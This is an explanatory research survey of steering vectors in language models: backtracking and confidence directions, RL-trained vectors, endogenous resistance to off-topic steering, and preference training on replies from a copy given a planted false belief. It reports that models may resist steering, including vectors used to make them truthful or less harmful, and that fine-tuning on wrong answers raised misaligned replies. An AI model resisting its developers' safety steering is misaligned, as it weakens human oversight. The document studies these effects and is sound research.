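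The model's state at the word "Wait" may reflect little more than the word itself. Ward and colleagues therefore computed their vectors from states 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking began, usually near the start of the previous sentence. These states come before the model changes course, so whatever distinguishes them could be part of the cause. Vectors from this window also triggered more backtracking than vectors from the point where backtracking began.

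In one problem, an ant has to walk along the edges of a cube to the opposite corner. The model suggests unfolding the cube into a flat net, writes that this might complicate things, then writes "wait" and tries another approach. In a case like this, the vector would come from the sentence about the possible complication.

The researchers then ran the same reasoning texts through the original Llama model and computed a second vector from its states. Adding this vector to the reasoning model triggered about as much backtracking as the reasoning model's own vector did. Neither vector made the original Llama backtrack. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

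Ward and colleagues conclude that Llama already represented something that tends to come before backtracking, and that fine-tuning taught the model to backtrack in response to it. If so, training a model to backtrack may require less new learning than it seems. This would fit Tsui's finding that 5,306 reasoning traces were enough to make Llama 3.1 8B correct many more planted errors.

It is unclear what the vector represents. The vector doesn't directly raise the probability of words such as "wait". Its direction is also present in much of the model's ordinary reasoning, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues think the vector is one of several signals that work together.

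The researchers measured backtracking mainly by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". The vector raised this share much more than random noise did, although noise had some effect too. The words became a poorer guide to backtracking as the steering got stronger. GPT-4o classified sentences containing "wait" as backtracking 63% of the time without steering, but only 48% of the time at the two highest strengths in that comparison. When the researchers read the sentences themselves, they counted about 83% as backtracking. They did not report whether the extra backtracking improved the answers.

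*Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) measured accuracy and found that steering vectors suppressed reflection more easily than they induced it. Vectors meant to encourage reflection consistently did worse than instructing the model to reflect.

### Steering a model's confidence

*On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model backtracks because it lacks confidence in its answer. The study used three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models: Qwen 3, Olmo 3 and a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The questions came from three mathematics datasets, including AIME 2026, and two multiple-choice datasets on science and general knowledge. Each model answered up to 200 questions per dataset, four times each.

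The researchers looked at the points where a model proposes an answer and could plausibly stop. A chain of thought had about eight such points on average, but in about 87% of chains the model proposed the same answer every time, so most rechecking confirmed its earlier answer.

At each proposal, Cheng and colleagues added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and calculated the expected rating from the probabilities of the ten digits. The confidence direction is the mean internal state for high ratings minus the mean for low ones. For comparison, they computed a commitment direction, the mean state at final proposals minus the mean at earlier ones.

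Steering with either the confidence direction or the commitment direction at a proposal changed the probability that the next word would be one such as "Wait". In Qwen 3, steering away from confidence raised that probability by 42 percentage points on average, and steering towards confidence lowered it by 22. The confidence direction worked about as well as the commitment direction, even though the researchers had not built it from examples of backtracking. The commitment direction, however, barely changed the models' confidence ratings. The two directions were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03.

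Steering a model towards doubt can make it reconsider an answer that is already correct. In one problem, Carrie has ten 20-dollar notes and 140 quarters, and spends all the quarters and three fifths of the notes. The R1-trained model correctly added 35 and 120 to get 155 dollars. Without steering, it stopped there. With steering towards doubt, it repeated the answer, reread the problem, wrote "Wait, hold on" and started again.

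Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a similar direction in Qwen3-8B without asking the model how confident it was. They used artificial conversations in which a model rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and the user replies with +1 or −1. The direction is the model's mean state after the part of a paragraph that satisfies the rule, minus its mean state before that part, measured once the model has worked out the rule. On AIME problems, steering towards success made Qwen backtrack less, and steering towards failure made it backtrack more.

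Jiang and colleagues also found a side effect of preference training. They used DPO to train 50 models to pick one favourite word, such as "grapefruit", from short lists. This raised the share of trials in which the favourite scored highest on the success direction from 21% to 36%. They asked 20 of these models to use their favourite word when naming parts of a program. The models wrote fewer comments, as Qwen had when steered towards success. Apparently, rewarding a behaviour can make a model more confident when that behaviour appears in unrelated work. Training a model to prefer phrases that announce a correction might likewise make it more confident in whatever follows them, even if it is wrong.

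### More reconsidering without better answers

Cheng and colleagues also steered the models continuously while the models continued writing after a proposal. When the proposal was not the last in its chain, steering towards doubt added about 2,500 tokens and nearly five proposals on average, while steering towards confidence removed about 1,300 tokens and four proposals.

To test whether this helped, they used questions that a model answered inconsistently. They selected wrong proposals where the model had found the right answer at some other point, and right proposals where it had ended on a wrong answer in another attempt. The table adds up the results for the three models.

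| Steering | Wrong proposals that led to a right answer | Right proposals that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121 of 744 (16%) | 58 of 652 (9%) |
| Towards doubt | 136 of 744 (18%) | 73 of 652 (11%) |
| Towards confidence | 97 of 744 (13%) | 45 of 652 (7%) |

Steering towards doubt rescued 15 more wrong answers and lost 15 more right ones. Yang and colleagues' formula shows when such a trade pays off. Doubt raises the chance of correcting a wrong answer by 2.0 points and lowers the chance of keeping a right one by 2.3. If *a* is the share of proposals that are right, doubt helps only when

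$$(1-a)\times 2.0 > a \times 2.3$$

So *a* must be below about 47%. This estimate is rough because it rests on a few answers to questions chosen for their inconsistency, but it shows why increasing doubt is a poor way to improve a model that is usually right.

Across all the proposals, steering towards doubt changed accuracy by +0.2 points for Olmo, −0.7 for Qwen and −1.2 for the R1-trained model. Cheng and colleagues chose steering strengths that kept accuracy roughly constant, so the near-zero change is partly by design. However, none of the strengths they tried raised accuracy by more than 0.4 points. Regenerating the continuations without steering changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +0.8 points, so gains this small could be chance. At twice the chosen strength, Qwen's accuracy fell by 41 points and its continuations grew by more than 14,000 tokens on average.

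Doubt can still be useful early in a chain of reasoning. Steering towards confidence from the first token shortened chains by 8% to 20% but lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Starting after the model had written 5,000 tokens avoided most of the accuracy loss but shortened the chains less. The researchers suggest that early steps influence much of what follows, so too much confidence there stops the model from backtracking when it matters.

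The same trade-off appears when a user objects. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) found a vector that stopped Qwen3-4B from abandoning right answers, but it also cut the share of wrong answers that the model corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. Applying the vector only when another signal predicted that the first answer was right raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points. With perfect knowledge of which answers were right, the gain would have been 6.9 points. These vectors change how readily a model reconsiders, but they don't help it identify which answers to reconsider.

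### Vectors trained with reinforcement learning

Researchers can use reinforcement learning to train a steering vector that raises accuracy, rather than computing one from examples. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues added one trainable vector after every layer and froze all the original weights. For Llama 3.1 8B, this means training 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or 131,072 numbers in total, in a model with 8 billion weights. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer in the required box and 0 otherwise.

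The table gives accuracy on GSM8K after training on that dataset in three ways.

| Model | Before training | Vectors only | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |

The vectors recovered between 88% and 100% of the gain from training all the weights. On the harder MATH problems, they scored 6.9 points higher than full training for the smaller general Qwen model and 1.6 to 5.3 points lower for the others. Sinii and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities a model already has. Their argument assumes that an added vector can amplify existing features but not create new ones.

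A model that starts at 0.6% on school mathematics may often fail to put its answer in the box, so part of the gain probably comes from learning the format.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, looked more closely at what such vectors do. The researchers trained vectors for Qwen2.5-Math 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and averaged each model's accuracy over six mathematics tests. Qwen reached 42.9% with vectors at every layer and 43.8% with full training. Llama reached 25.8% with vectors and 26.4% with full training.

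These gains look smaller if the untrained models always choose the most likely next token. In the main tests, all the models picked tokens at random according to their probabilities. Untrained Llama scored 11.7% this way, but 21.5% when it always chose the most likely token. Much of Llama's improvement could therefore come from training that made its choices less random.

The researchers also trained a vector at one layer at a time. A vector at Qwen's last layer alone produced about half the improvement of full training, largely by making the model start its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the untrained model's score by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Llama's last-layer vector similarly made that model more likely to start with "Step", though the effect was weaker.

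The vector at Qwen's second-to-last layer instead acts mainly through the part of the next layer that processes each token separately. It has little effect on attention, which brings in information from other tokens. It makes the model more likely to write words that refer to the working, such as "calculations" instead of "solution". It also makes line breaks and the symbols that open Python comments more likely. The researchers suggest this may keep the model from finishing too early.

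Neither of these effects corrects an error. A model that starts with "To" may work through the problem more carefully and make fewer mistakes in the first place. The most effective single vectors for Qwen were in the middle layers, where the researchers could not identify the mechanism, so some of those vectors might encourage the model to check its work.

The earlier paper reports a hint of this in Llama. Its vector at layer 17 pointed towards words such as "correctness" and "confirmation", and the researchers suggest that the model checks its steps there. The vector at layer 2 pointed towards programming terms and names such as Pelosi and Switzerland. The researchers link the names to the characters and places in word problems, but the example shows how easily people can explain any list of words this way. They also warn that later layers can transform what a vector adds. Neither paper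 includes a count of the errors the models corrected.

Vectors trained on one model sometimes work in a related one. Vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5 7B gave the instruction-tuned version 55% of the gain it got from its own vectors, but vectors from the mathematics version made it perform worse. A developer who saves a vector with a model would therefore need to test the vector again after any further fine-tuning.

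### Vectors that guide the training of the weights

Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, used vectors during training and removed them afterwards, so any benefit had to be in the weights. Their method for supervised fine-tuning starts from the fact that the example answers differ from what the model would write itself. Before training, the model writes its own answer to each question. The researchers then run both answers through the model and subtract one mean internal state from the other:

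$$\delta_i = \bar{h}_{\text{example}} - \bar{h}_{\text{own}}$$

During training, they push the model's state at a middle layer slightly in the direction $\delta_i$ at every token of the example answer. The version that usually worked best rotates the state towards the target instead of adding to it, which keeps the state's length the same. The model still learns to predict the example answer, but from a state already shifted towards that answer.

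Chen and colleagues think that applying the vector during training improves what the model learns because the vector supplies much of the example's style and format, which leaves the weights to learn what makes the answer correct. Consistent with this, training without the vector moved the model's internal state partly in the vector's direction, whereas training with it moved the state in an almost unrelated direction. They have not tested the explanation directly.

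In reinforcement learning, the vector never touches the model's internal state. The training method, GRPO, learns nothing from a question if all eight attempts at it are wrong, because their rewards don't differ. This is the mirror image of Kim and colleagues' problem with questions that a model nearly always gets right. Chen and colleagues compute the mean state for right attempts minus the mean for wrong ones, and use this direction to rank the wrong attempts. Each wrong attempt's learning signal $A$, which GRPO calls its advantage, becomes

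$$A' = A + 0.1\,z$$

where $z$ measures how far the attempt's state points in the "right" direction compared with the other attempts at that question. If all eight are wrong, every $A$ is 0. An attempt with $z$ = 1.5 then gets +0.15 and becomes more likely, while one with $z$ = −1 gets −0.1 and becomes less likely. The method therefore reinforces some wrong answers, betting that they are closer to being right.

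The table compares training with and without the vector.

| Training | Model and test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 59.1% | 64.1% |
| SFT | Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 43.2% | 47.4% |
| SFT on a reasoning model's answers | Qwen2.5 1.5B, MATH | 21.2% | 33.6% |
| RL | Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 77.7% | 78.4% |
| RL | Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | 81.8% | 84.5% |

In supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K, random vectors lowered the small Qwen model's accuracy by 4.3 points, so the vector's direction matters. Three repeated runs confirmed the gain from the steering vectors in this setting, which averaged 3.9 points.

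The 12-point gain in the third row is less impressive than it looks because the small model had an unsuitable teacher. It struggled to learn from the long answers of Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, and the vector made up for only part of this problem. Switching to a Qwen teacher that writes shorter chains helped more, and the small model reached 41.6% without any vector.

The gains in reinforcement learning were smaller. Over three runs with the small Qwen model, the vector raised average accuracy from 77.6% to 78.1%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. An existing method for questions with only wrong attempts reached 78.6%, and combining it with the vector reached 78.9%.

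Chen and colleagues identify three conditions under which the vectors fail:

- **Programming tasks.** The difference between the example program and the model's own is mostly a matter of style. In two Qwen models, this direction pointed partly away from the one that separates programs that pass their tests from programs that fail. Using the pass-or-fail direction instead raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 64.8% to 66.0%.
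- **The wrong layer.** The middle layer that suited Qwen slightly lowered Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on GSM8K, from 62.1% to 61.8%. Either of two other layers raised it to 63.3%.
- **Adding the vector after training.** A model trained with the vector did worse when the vector was also present during use. Adding it to the small Qwen model after ordinary fine-tuning cut GSM8K accuracy from 59.1% to 44.4%.

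A direction can therefore be a useful training signal even if adding it at run time is harmful, and the reverse might also be true. So the weak results from steering with confidence directions don't rule them out as training signals. Chen and colleagues built their vectors from example answers or from right and wrong attempts, and didn't try a backtracking or confidence direction.

### No direct test on contradictory questions

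None of these experiments gave a model a question whose premises contradict each other. In Lee's experiments, a user disagreed with the model's answer, but the questions were sound. The evidence on backtracking, confidence and trained vectors comes mostly from mathematics problems with one right answer, where rechecking can show whether the answer is correct. With contradictory premises, a model could recheck every step repeatedly and find no error.

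The nearest test is *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), which steered models on a task with the labels "entailment" (one statement follows from another) and "contradiction". On contradiction items, almost all the models' successes were "contradiction" answers, and their failures were "entailment" answers. A vector computed from successes and failures therefore mostly captures a preference for one label over the other. A vector built a second way had the same weakness, and steering with it cut accuracy on entailment items to 44.2%.

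The same problem would affect a vector built from Islam and colleagues' logic puzzles. The correct answer to the contradictory puzzles is "Indeterminate", and most models that fail them answer "True". Adding the vector could raise the score on these puzzles just by making the model say "Indeterminate" more often. To rule this out, researchers would have to check that the steered model still answers "True" when the premises are consistent.

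## Recovery while a steering vector pushes the model off topic

A steering vector can also confuse a model. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models simple questions while adding a vector for an unrelated subject at every token of the answer. The largest model they tested, Llama 3.3 70B, sometimes stopped partway, wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to the question, even though the vector was still pushing it off topic. They call this endogenous steering resistance because the recovery comes from within the model, not from a user or a tool.

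A conflict between the question and off-topic text is easier to resolve than one between two premises. The question sets the topic, so a model that detects it has strayed can discard the off-topic text. Recovery is still difficult because the steering vector keeps pushing the model off topic during the attempt.

### From probability to body positions

McKenzie and colleagues published a transcript in which Llama answers a question about how to calculate probability while a vector steers it toward lists of human body positions. The answer begins with the claim that the method depends on the position of the body. The instructions for the standing position are to lean forward with closed eyes and count how often you feel a "zap". The answer moves on to a sitting position, then breaks off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and an apology. It starts again with probability as a branch of mathematics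 and a method based on counting possible outcomes.

Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends, so the vector still had some influence.

The researchers took their vectors from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, each with its own direction. People label a feature by the kind of text that activates it. The researchers left out features that the question would activate anyway. They also left out abstract features, because it is hard to tell when an answer has drifted towards an abstract idea.

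Weak steering has little effect and very strong steering produces gibberish, so for each feature the researchers looked for a strength at which first attempts would average about 30 points, compared with about 91 without steering. Vectors made from Wikipedia article titles, without the autoencoder, gave a similar recovery rate, so the effect doesn't depend on the autoencoder.

### How often a restart helps

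The main test used 38 everyday questions, such as how to add fractions or fold a fitted sheet. Haiku split each answer into attempts wherever the model openly started over, and scored each attempt. The restart rate is the share of answers with more than one attempt. The improvement rate is the share of those answers in which the last attempt scored higher than the first. Multiplying them gives the share of all answers in which the model restarted and did better:

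$$\text{recovery rate} = \text{restart rate} \times \text{improvement rate}$$

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers (about 360) and improved in 51% of those (about 185), so it recovered in 3.8% of all steered answers. The four smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and three versions of Gemma 2, restarted in at most 1.2% of answers and recovered in under 1%. Without steering, no model restarted in any of 7,892 answers.

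The next table compares Llama 3.3 70B's results in the main test with three variations. The improvement rates follow from the other two columns.

| Condition | Restart rate | Improvement rate | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 7.4% | 51% | 3.8% |
| With an instruction to watch for drift | 31.7% | 47% | 14.8% |
| With 26 selected features removed | 5.5% | 51% | 2.8% |
| With 26 random features removed | 7.9% | 53% | 4.2% |

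Any rise in score counts as an improvement, so some recoveries are partial and some may be luck. The measures also miss answers that gradually return to the question without an explicit restart. McKenzie and colleagues built a second judge to find these silent recoveries, but left it out of their results because its ratings were too high. Answers it rated at least 8 out of 10 for recovery got an average of 3.3 from a human. Four other judge models agreed with Haiku at least 90% of the time on whether an answer contained an explicit restart.

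It is unclear why only the largest model recovered with any regularity. It differs from the others in size, architecture and training, and the effects of these differences can't be separated with only five models. An informal test in *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* (2026) also found an effect of size. When a vector pushed larger Gemma 3 models towards a false answer about a bird, they became incoherent before they gave it, which is a kind of resistance but not recovery. None of McKenzie and colleagues' five models was a reasoning model, so the low recovery rates may not apply to models that routinely check their work.

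### An instruction to watch for drift

The second row of the table shows the results when the question included an extra sentence telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic. With this instruction, Llama 3.3 70B restarted and recovered about four times as often. Its first attempts were about as bad as before, and a restart was no more likely to help, so the improvement came from restarting more often.

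Smaller models gained less. Llama 3.1 8B's recovery rate rose from 0.4% to 2.2%.

In Sadowski and Chudziak's tax cases, models also used more of their ability to detect a problem when a prompt asked them to look for one. The instruction in the steering experiment may also make models interrupt answers that are already on topic. The control without steering left the instruction out, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

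### Features that contribute to restarts

To find what inside the model leads to restarts, McKenzie and colleagues paired each question with the answer to a different one, such as a question about fractions with an answer about omelettes. They found 26 features that behaved differently on mismatched pairs than on correct ones, then removed those features' contribution from the residual stream while the model answered under steering. Restarts fell by 25% and recoveries by 27%, while first attempts scored about the same. Removing random features that were active about as often and as strongly had no such effect.

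The researchers nicknamed the 26 features off-topic detectors, but only about half were clearly more active on mismatched answers, and several of the rest were more active on correct ones. Some have labels about hesitation or the need to correct something, so they may help produce the words of a restart and have little to do with detecting drift.

On 20 new questions, removing all 26 features cut the recovery rate from 5.0% to 3.8%. With about 240 answers in each condition, that is a drop from 12 recoveries to 9, so the larger experiment is better evidence that the features contribute. They are clearly not the whole mechanism. Hodgeson (2026) notes in *Endogenous Steering Resistance*, an article for the company where most of the researchers work, that 73% of the effect remains unexplained.

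The features were also 4.4 times as active in the off-topic part of answers that later recovered as in answers that stayed on topic. This shows that they respond to drift, but showing that they predict a restart would require a comparison with answers that went off topic and never recovered.

### Noticing the drift and withstanding the push

A model that restarts its answer under steering may be detecting the disturbance in its internal state, or it may only be reacting to its own text about body positions, which doesn't answer the question. To distinguish these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers that had gone off topic, put them in the model's turn and let Llama 3.3 70B continue without steering.

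Llama restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of these answers, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95% of the restarts improved the score. With steering on throughout, it restarted in 2% to 3% of answers to the same questions, and about half of those restarts improved the score. Restarts under steering are rarer here than in the main test because the researchers needed long off-topic openings, which excluded answers with an early restart. So the off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, even without the vector. The vector makes restarts rarer and about half as likely to improve the score.

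Even without steering, Llama did not openly restart in at least 86% of cases with an off-topic opening. *Self-Correction Bench* describes a similar blind spot in models for their own errors.

The other control tests whether the answer stays on topic after a restart just because models tend to continue in the manner of the text so far. A few sentences about probability, for example, might be enough to keep the answer on probability. For 447 recoveries, McKenzie and colleagues gave the model an on-topic opening of matching length, kept the steering on and scored the continuation.

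| Text scored, with steering on | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answer with no opening supplied | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an on-topic opening | 30.4 |
| What the model wrote after its own restart | 54.5 |

An on-topic opening accounts for 22 points of the 46-point difference between the first row and the last. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that ordinary continuation can't fully explain why the model stays on topic. But they ran the test on recoveries, where the second attempt went well by definition, while the continuations in the middle row could go well or badly. That selection may account for some of the remaining 24 points.

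If the remaining recovery is real, part of it may happen without deliberate checking. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found evidence that later layers move a disturbed internal state back towards the states ordinary text produces, though they did not study restarts.

### Teaching a smaller model to restart

McKenzie and colleagues then tried to train this behaviour into Llama 3.1 8B, using examples written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each example contained a question from the same set of 38 and a response that digressed into one of 50 unrelated subjects for a few sentences, acknowledged the digression and then answered the question. In one, an explanation of how to add two fractions turns into an account of Roman aqueducts. After "Wait, that's not quite right", it returns to fractions and finds a common denominator.

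The researchers masked the loss on the text about aqueducts, so the model trained only on the text from "Wait" onwards. They mixed these staged restarts with direct answers to the same questions in nine proportions, from 10% to 90% restarts. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each mixture with LoRA, without any steering.

Fine-tuning can change how sensitive a model is to a steering vector, and a copy that goes off topic less has fewer chances to restart. The researchers therefore reset the steering strengths for every copy so that first attempts were about equally poor. They then collected about 1,400 steered answers from each copy.

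The model restarted more often when its training data contained more staged restarts. The improvement rate stayed flat across the mixtures, meaning that each restart was about as likely to help whether the data contained many staged restarts or few. McKenzie and colleagues report that the recovery rate rose from 0.4% before fine-tuning to 18.3% after. The whole increase came from more frequent restarts.

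It is less certain whether the improvement rate also matches the original model's, because the original restarted in at most 1.2% of 4,512 answers, or about 54, which is a small sample for comparison.

Llama was trained to restart using text that Claude had staged, and it also restarted when steering pushed its own writing off topic. Models trained on planted arithmetic errors had much more trouble recognising their own errors. Drift off topic is probably easier to recognise because a paragraph about aqueducts clashes with a question about fractions, whereas a model's own wrong sum is the answer it assigns the highest probability.

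### Why the second attempts did not improve

The training may have taught the model to write what looks like a correction without teaching it to correct itself. McKenzie and colleagues lean towards this explanation, suggesting that genuine self-monitoring may take more than imitating examples. They caution that they tried only one recipe, with one small model and one style of staged example, and that a different recipe might do better. They add that the original model may also have been correcting as well as it could whenever it restarted.

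The steering itself may have set that limit. It continued during the second attempt, so it could have pushed the model off topic again even if the model had learned to correct itself well. The test with steered openings makes this plausible, since Llama 3.3 70B's improvement rate was about 95% with the vector off and about 50% with it on. The smaller model probably didn't lack the knowledge, because its training data included good answers to the same 38 questions.

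Switching the vector off at each restart would help show why some of the fine-tuned model's second attempts fail. If they then nearly always succeeded, the steering would be causing the failures. If they still failed about as often, the training would have taught the model little more than when to write "Wait".

Other training methods can also raise the recovery rate by making the model restart or use words like "wait" more often, even if it gets no better at correcting itself. Reporting the restart rate and the improvement rate separately shows which has changed. Neither rate measures how often the model interrupts good answers. Measuring that would require testing the fine-tuned copies without steering.

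### Reporting a disturbance without resisting it

*Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) found a similar split with a different kind of training. They fine-tuned seven models to report whether someone had injected a vector and which concept it stood for, such as London. They added each vector at a single token of the prompt, not throughout the answer. The best model detected 95.5% of the vectors for concepts it had not seen in training, and no model reported a vector when there was none.

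They then asked five of the models 150 factual questions while a vector pushed each model towards a particular wrong answer. All five gave that wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than before the training.

The increase is partly due to the trained models staying fluent at high strengths, where the original models often wrote gibberish, which doesn't count as the wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen2.5 32B's answers were incoherent. The training also did some damage. Gemma 2 9B, which had the largest increase in wrong answers, fell from 82.8% to 13.0% accuracy on GSM8K. The results are therefore weak evidence that learning to detect a vector makes a model easier to steer, but they give no sign that it makes a model harder to steer.

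Fonseca Rivera and Africa think resistance to steering probably needs its own training objective, such as rewarding correct answers given while a vector is present. For restarts, that would mean training with the steering on, so the model could practise its second attempts under the same steering that spoils them. McKenzie and colleagues' staged examples did not allow this.

Such training would need to be selective, because developers also use steering vectors to make models more truthful or less harmful, and a model that learned to resist every vector could resist those too. McKenzie and colleagues tested only vectors for irrelevant topics, so it is unknown whether Llama would also recover from a helpful vector.

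## Preference training with models given false beliefs

Most of the training methods so far depend on problems with a known right answer, so it is easy to tell a good revision from a bad one. In *Unsolved for the Model, Gradeable for Us*, Jamei (2026) tried to train a model to reason through conflicting beliefs, where there is often no answer to check against. Jamei planted a false belief in one copy of a model, collected that copy's better and worse replies to evidence against the belief, and used them to train a second copy without the false belief.

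Jamei published this small study alone, on a website, in February 2026. AI coding assistants wrote all the code, and Jamei warns that nobody has independently audited the benchmark evaluations. Jamei presents the results as an early check on whether the idea is workable. They show that training made a model favour replies that engage with a contradiction, but not that training improved the model's reasoning.

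### Planting the false belief

In the paper's main example, the false belief is that organisms can deliberately change their own inherited DNA to suit a future environment. Jamei likens it to Lamarckism, a theory of evolution from before Darwin. Jamei fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LoRA on 25 question-and-answer pairs that express this belief. In one pair, the question is how animals survive when their habitat suddenly gets hotter or colder, and the answer is that each animal senses the change and reworks its DNA.

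The training data also included four true answers that are hard to reconcile with the false belief. One describes the Luria–Delbrück experiment, which found that some bacteria were resistant to a virus before they were exposed to it. If organisms could rewrite their DNA on demand, resistance should appear only after exposure. Training stopped once the copy reliably gave the false answer to new questions.

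A model can hold a false belief alongside true beliefs that contradict it. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that false beliefs planted in a Llama-3 8B model did not always spread to related beliefs.

To bring out the conflict, Jamei then asked the altered copy what inherited changes should look like if organisms can rewrite their DNA, and how that compares with what we observe. Jamei also wrote the start of the reply, which states the Luria–Delbrück result, then the false belief, and ends with "So basically," for the copy to continue. Because the reply already contains both claims, the copy doesn't have to recall the conflicting evidence.

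### Grading the replies

The altered copy answered each prompt once by always choosing the most likely token, and 12 more times by choosing tokens much more randomly. In the DNA example, when it chose the most likely tokens, it kept to the false belief and said that life "actively adjusts its own hereditary DNA". In one of the more random replies, it worked out what the belief predicts and added that what we see in evolution "doesn't quite match that prediction".

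GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 10. Jamei told it which belief was false and what the truth was.

| Score | What the reply does |
|---|---|
| 9–10 | Identifies the contradiction and resolves it correctly |
| 7–8 | Shows clear awareness of the conflict and tries to correct itself |
| 5–6 | Expresses vague uncertainty, not clearly about the contradiction |
| 3–4 | Confidently treats the conflicting claims as compatible |
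| 1–2 | Insists on the false belief and ignores the evidence |

Each training pair combines a most likely reply that scored 5 or less, which Jamei calls compliant, with a random reply that scored more than 5, which Jamei calls recovering.

To tell whether a reply doubts the right assumption, the grader needs to know only which false belief Jamei planted. It can check that the reply questions whether organisms can rewrite their DNA rather than the Luria–Delbrück result, so it doesn't have to be a better scientist than the model. On an open scientific question, nobody knows which assumption is wrong, so nobody could reliably grade replies this way.

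The cut-off is generous, though. A reply that scores 6 counts as recovering even if it expresses only vague uncertainty, and Jamei lists generic hedging among the habits the training should avoid. The preferred reply about DNA notes the mismatch and asks the user to explain it, but doesn't identify the false assumption. The pairs may therefore teach a model to notice conflicts more than to resolve them. Retraining with only replies that scored 7 or more would show how much the vaguer ones matter.

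### Why Jamei trained a clean copy

Jamei first planned to give a single model the false belief, train it to recover, and then remove the belief. But planting the belief changed the weights substantially, and reversing the change proved unstable. Jamei instead used DPO to train a clean copy of Llama on the altered copy's replies.

Removing the belief is difficult because the recovery training would have started from weights that already contained it. Reversing the earlier change could then damage what the model had learned since. Let $U$ be the fine-tuning that plants the belief, $U^{-1}$ its reversal, and $Q$ the recovery training. Reading from right to left, the original plan gives the same result as training a clean copy only if

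$$U^{-1}\,Q\,U \approx Q$$

This holds if $U$ and $Q$ lead to the same model in either order. Jamei sees no general reason why they should, but suggests that a suitable training algorithm might make it roughly true. Researchers could check by training in both orders and comparing the resulting models.

A clean copy may also be safer. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to mathematics problems and then asked it unrelated questions. As the training answers became more wrong, the share of misaligned replies (those that conflict with how a model should behave) rose from 4% to over 60%. Jamei's clean copy never trains on the questions and answers that plant a belief, although its preferred replies come from an altered model. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not fall, but MMLU does not test for misaligned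 behaviour. Asking the trained copy the same unrelated questions would reveal any such behaviour.

### Paradoxes that can be resolved

A model trained only on real contradictions might learn to doubt everything. To discourage this, Jamei used a model with no planted belief to build additional pairs from apparent paradoxes.

One prompt points out that heat left alone flows from hot to cold, yet a heat pump moves heat from cold outdoor air into a warmer house. These facts don't conflict, because the pump uses electricity to do the work of moving the heat. The preferred reply explains this, and the rejected one expresses needless doubt about thermodynamics.

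The heat-pump prompt has the same layout as the DNA example, with two claims followed by "So basically", so the model has to use the content of the claims to decide whether to doubt them. This makes the paradoxes a sensible control for selectivity. However, all 90 paradox pairs come from six scenarios, and Jamei did not test the trained models on new ones. A better test would mix unfamiliar paradoxes with real contradictions and count how often a model doubts each kind.

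### Results on new false beliefs

Jamei trained one version of the model on 358 pairs from 55 false beliefs, and another on the same pairs plus the 90 paradox pairs. The test used 382 pairs from 56 other false beliefs. For each pair, Jamei calculated how strongly the model favours the recovering reply $y^+$ over the compliant reply $y^-$, given the prompt $x$:

$$m = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

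A pair counts as improved if training raised this margin. In a second test, Jamei gave both trained versions and the original Llama the 56 new beliefs, and GPT-4 scored their replies.

| Measure | False beliefs only | With paradoxes added |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a higher margin | 79.6% | 77.2% |
| The same, with each log-probability divided by reply length | 80.4% | 76.2% |
| Average rise in the margin | 7.61 | 5.71 |
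| Average gain in GPT-4's score over the original Llama | 1.40 | 1.18 |

If training had no consistent effect, roughly half the margins would rise. The share that rose was near 80%, well above half, even though the pairs are not independent because about seven share each belief. The two versions differ by only 9 to 16 pairs, which could be due to chance.

The test beliefs were new, but some may have covered the same subjects as the training beliefs, because Jamei did not try to keep similar beliefs from appearing in both sets. Training on beliefs about science and testing on beliefs about history would show whether the effect extends to a different subject.

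### Shortcuts in the training pairs

The preferred replies were about 15% longer than the rejected ones, and Jamei warns that they may also be more formal or contain more hedging. DPO could have taught the model any of these differences. Dividing by length, as in the table's second row, doesn't rule out that the model learned to prefer a wordier style.

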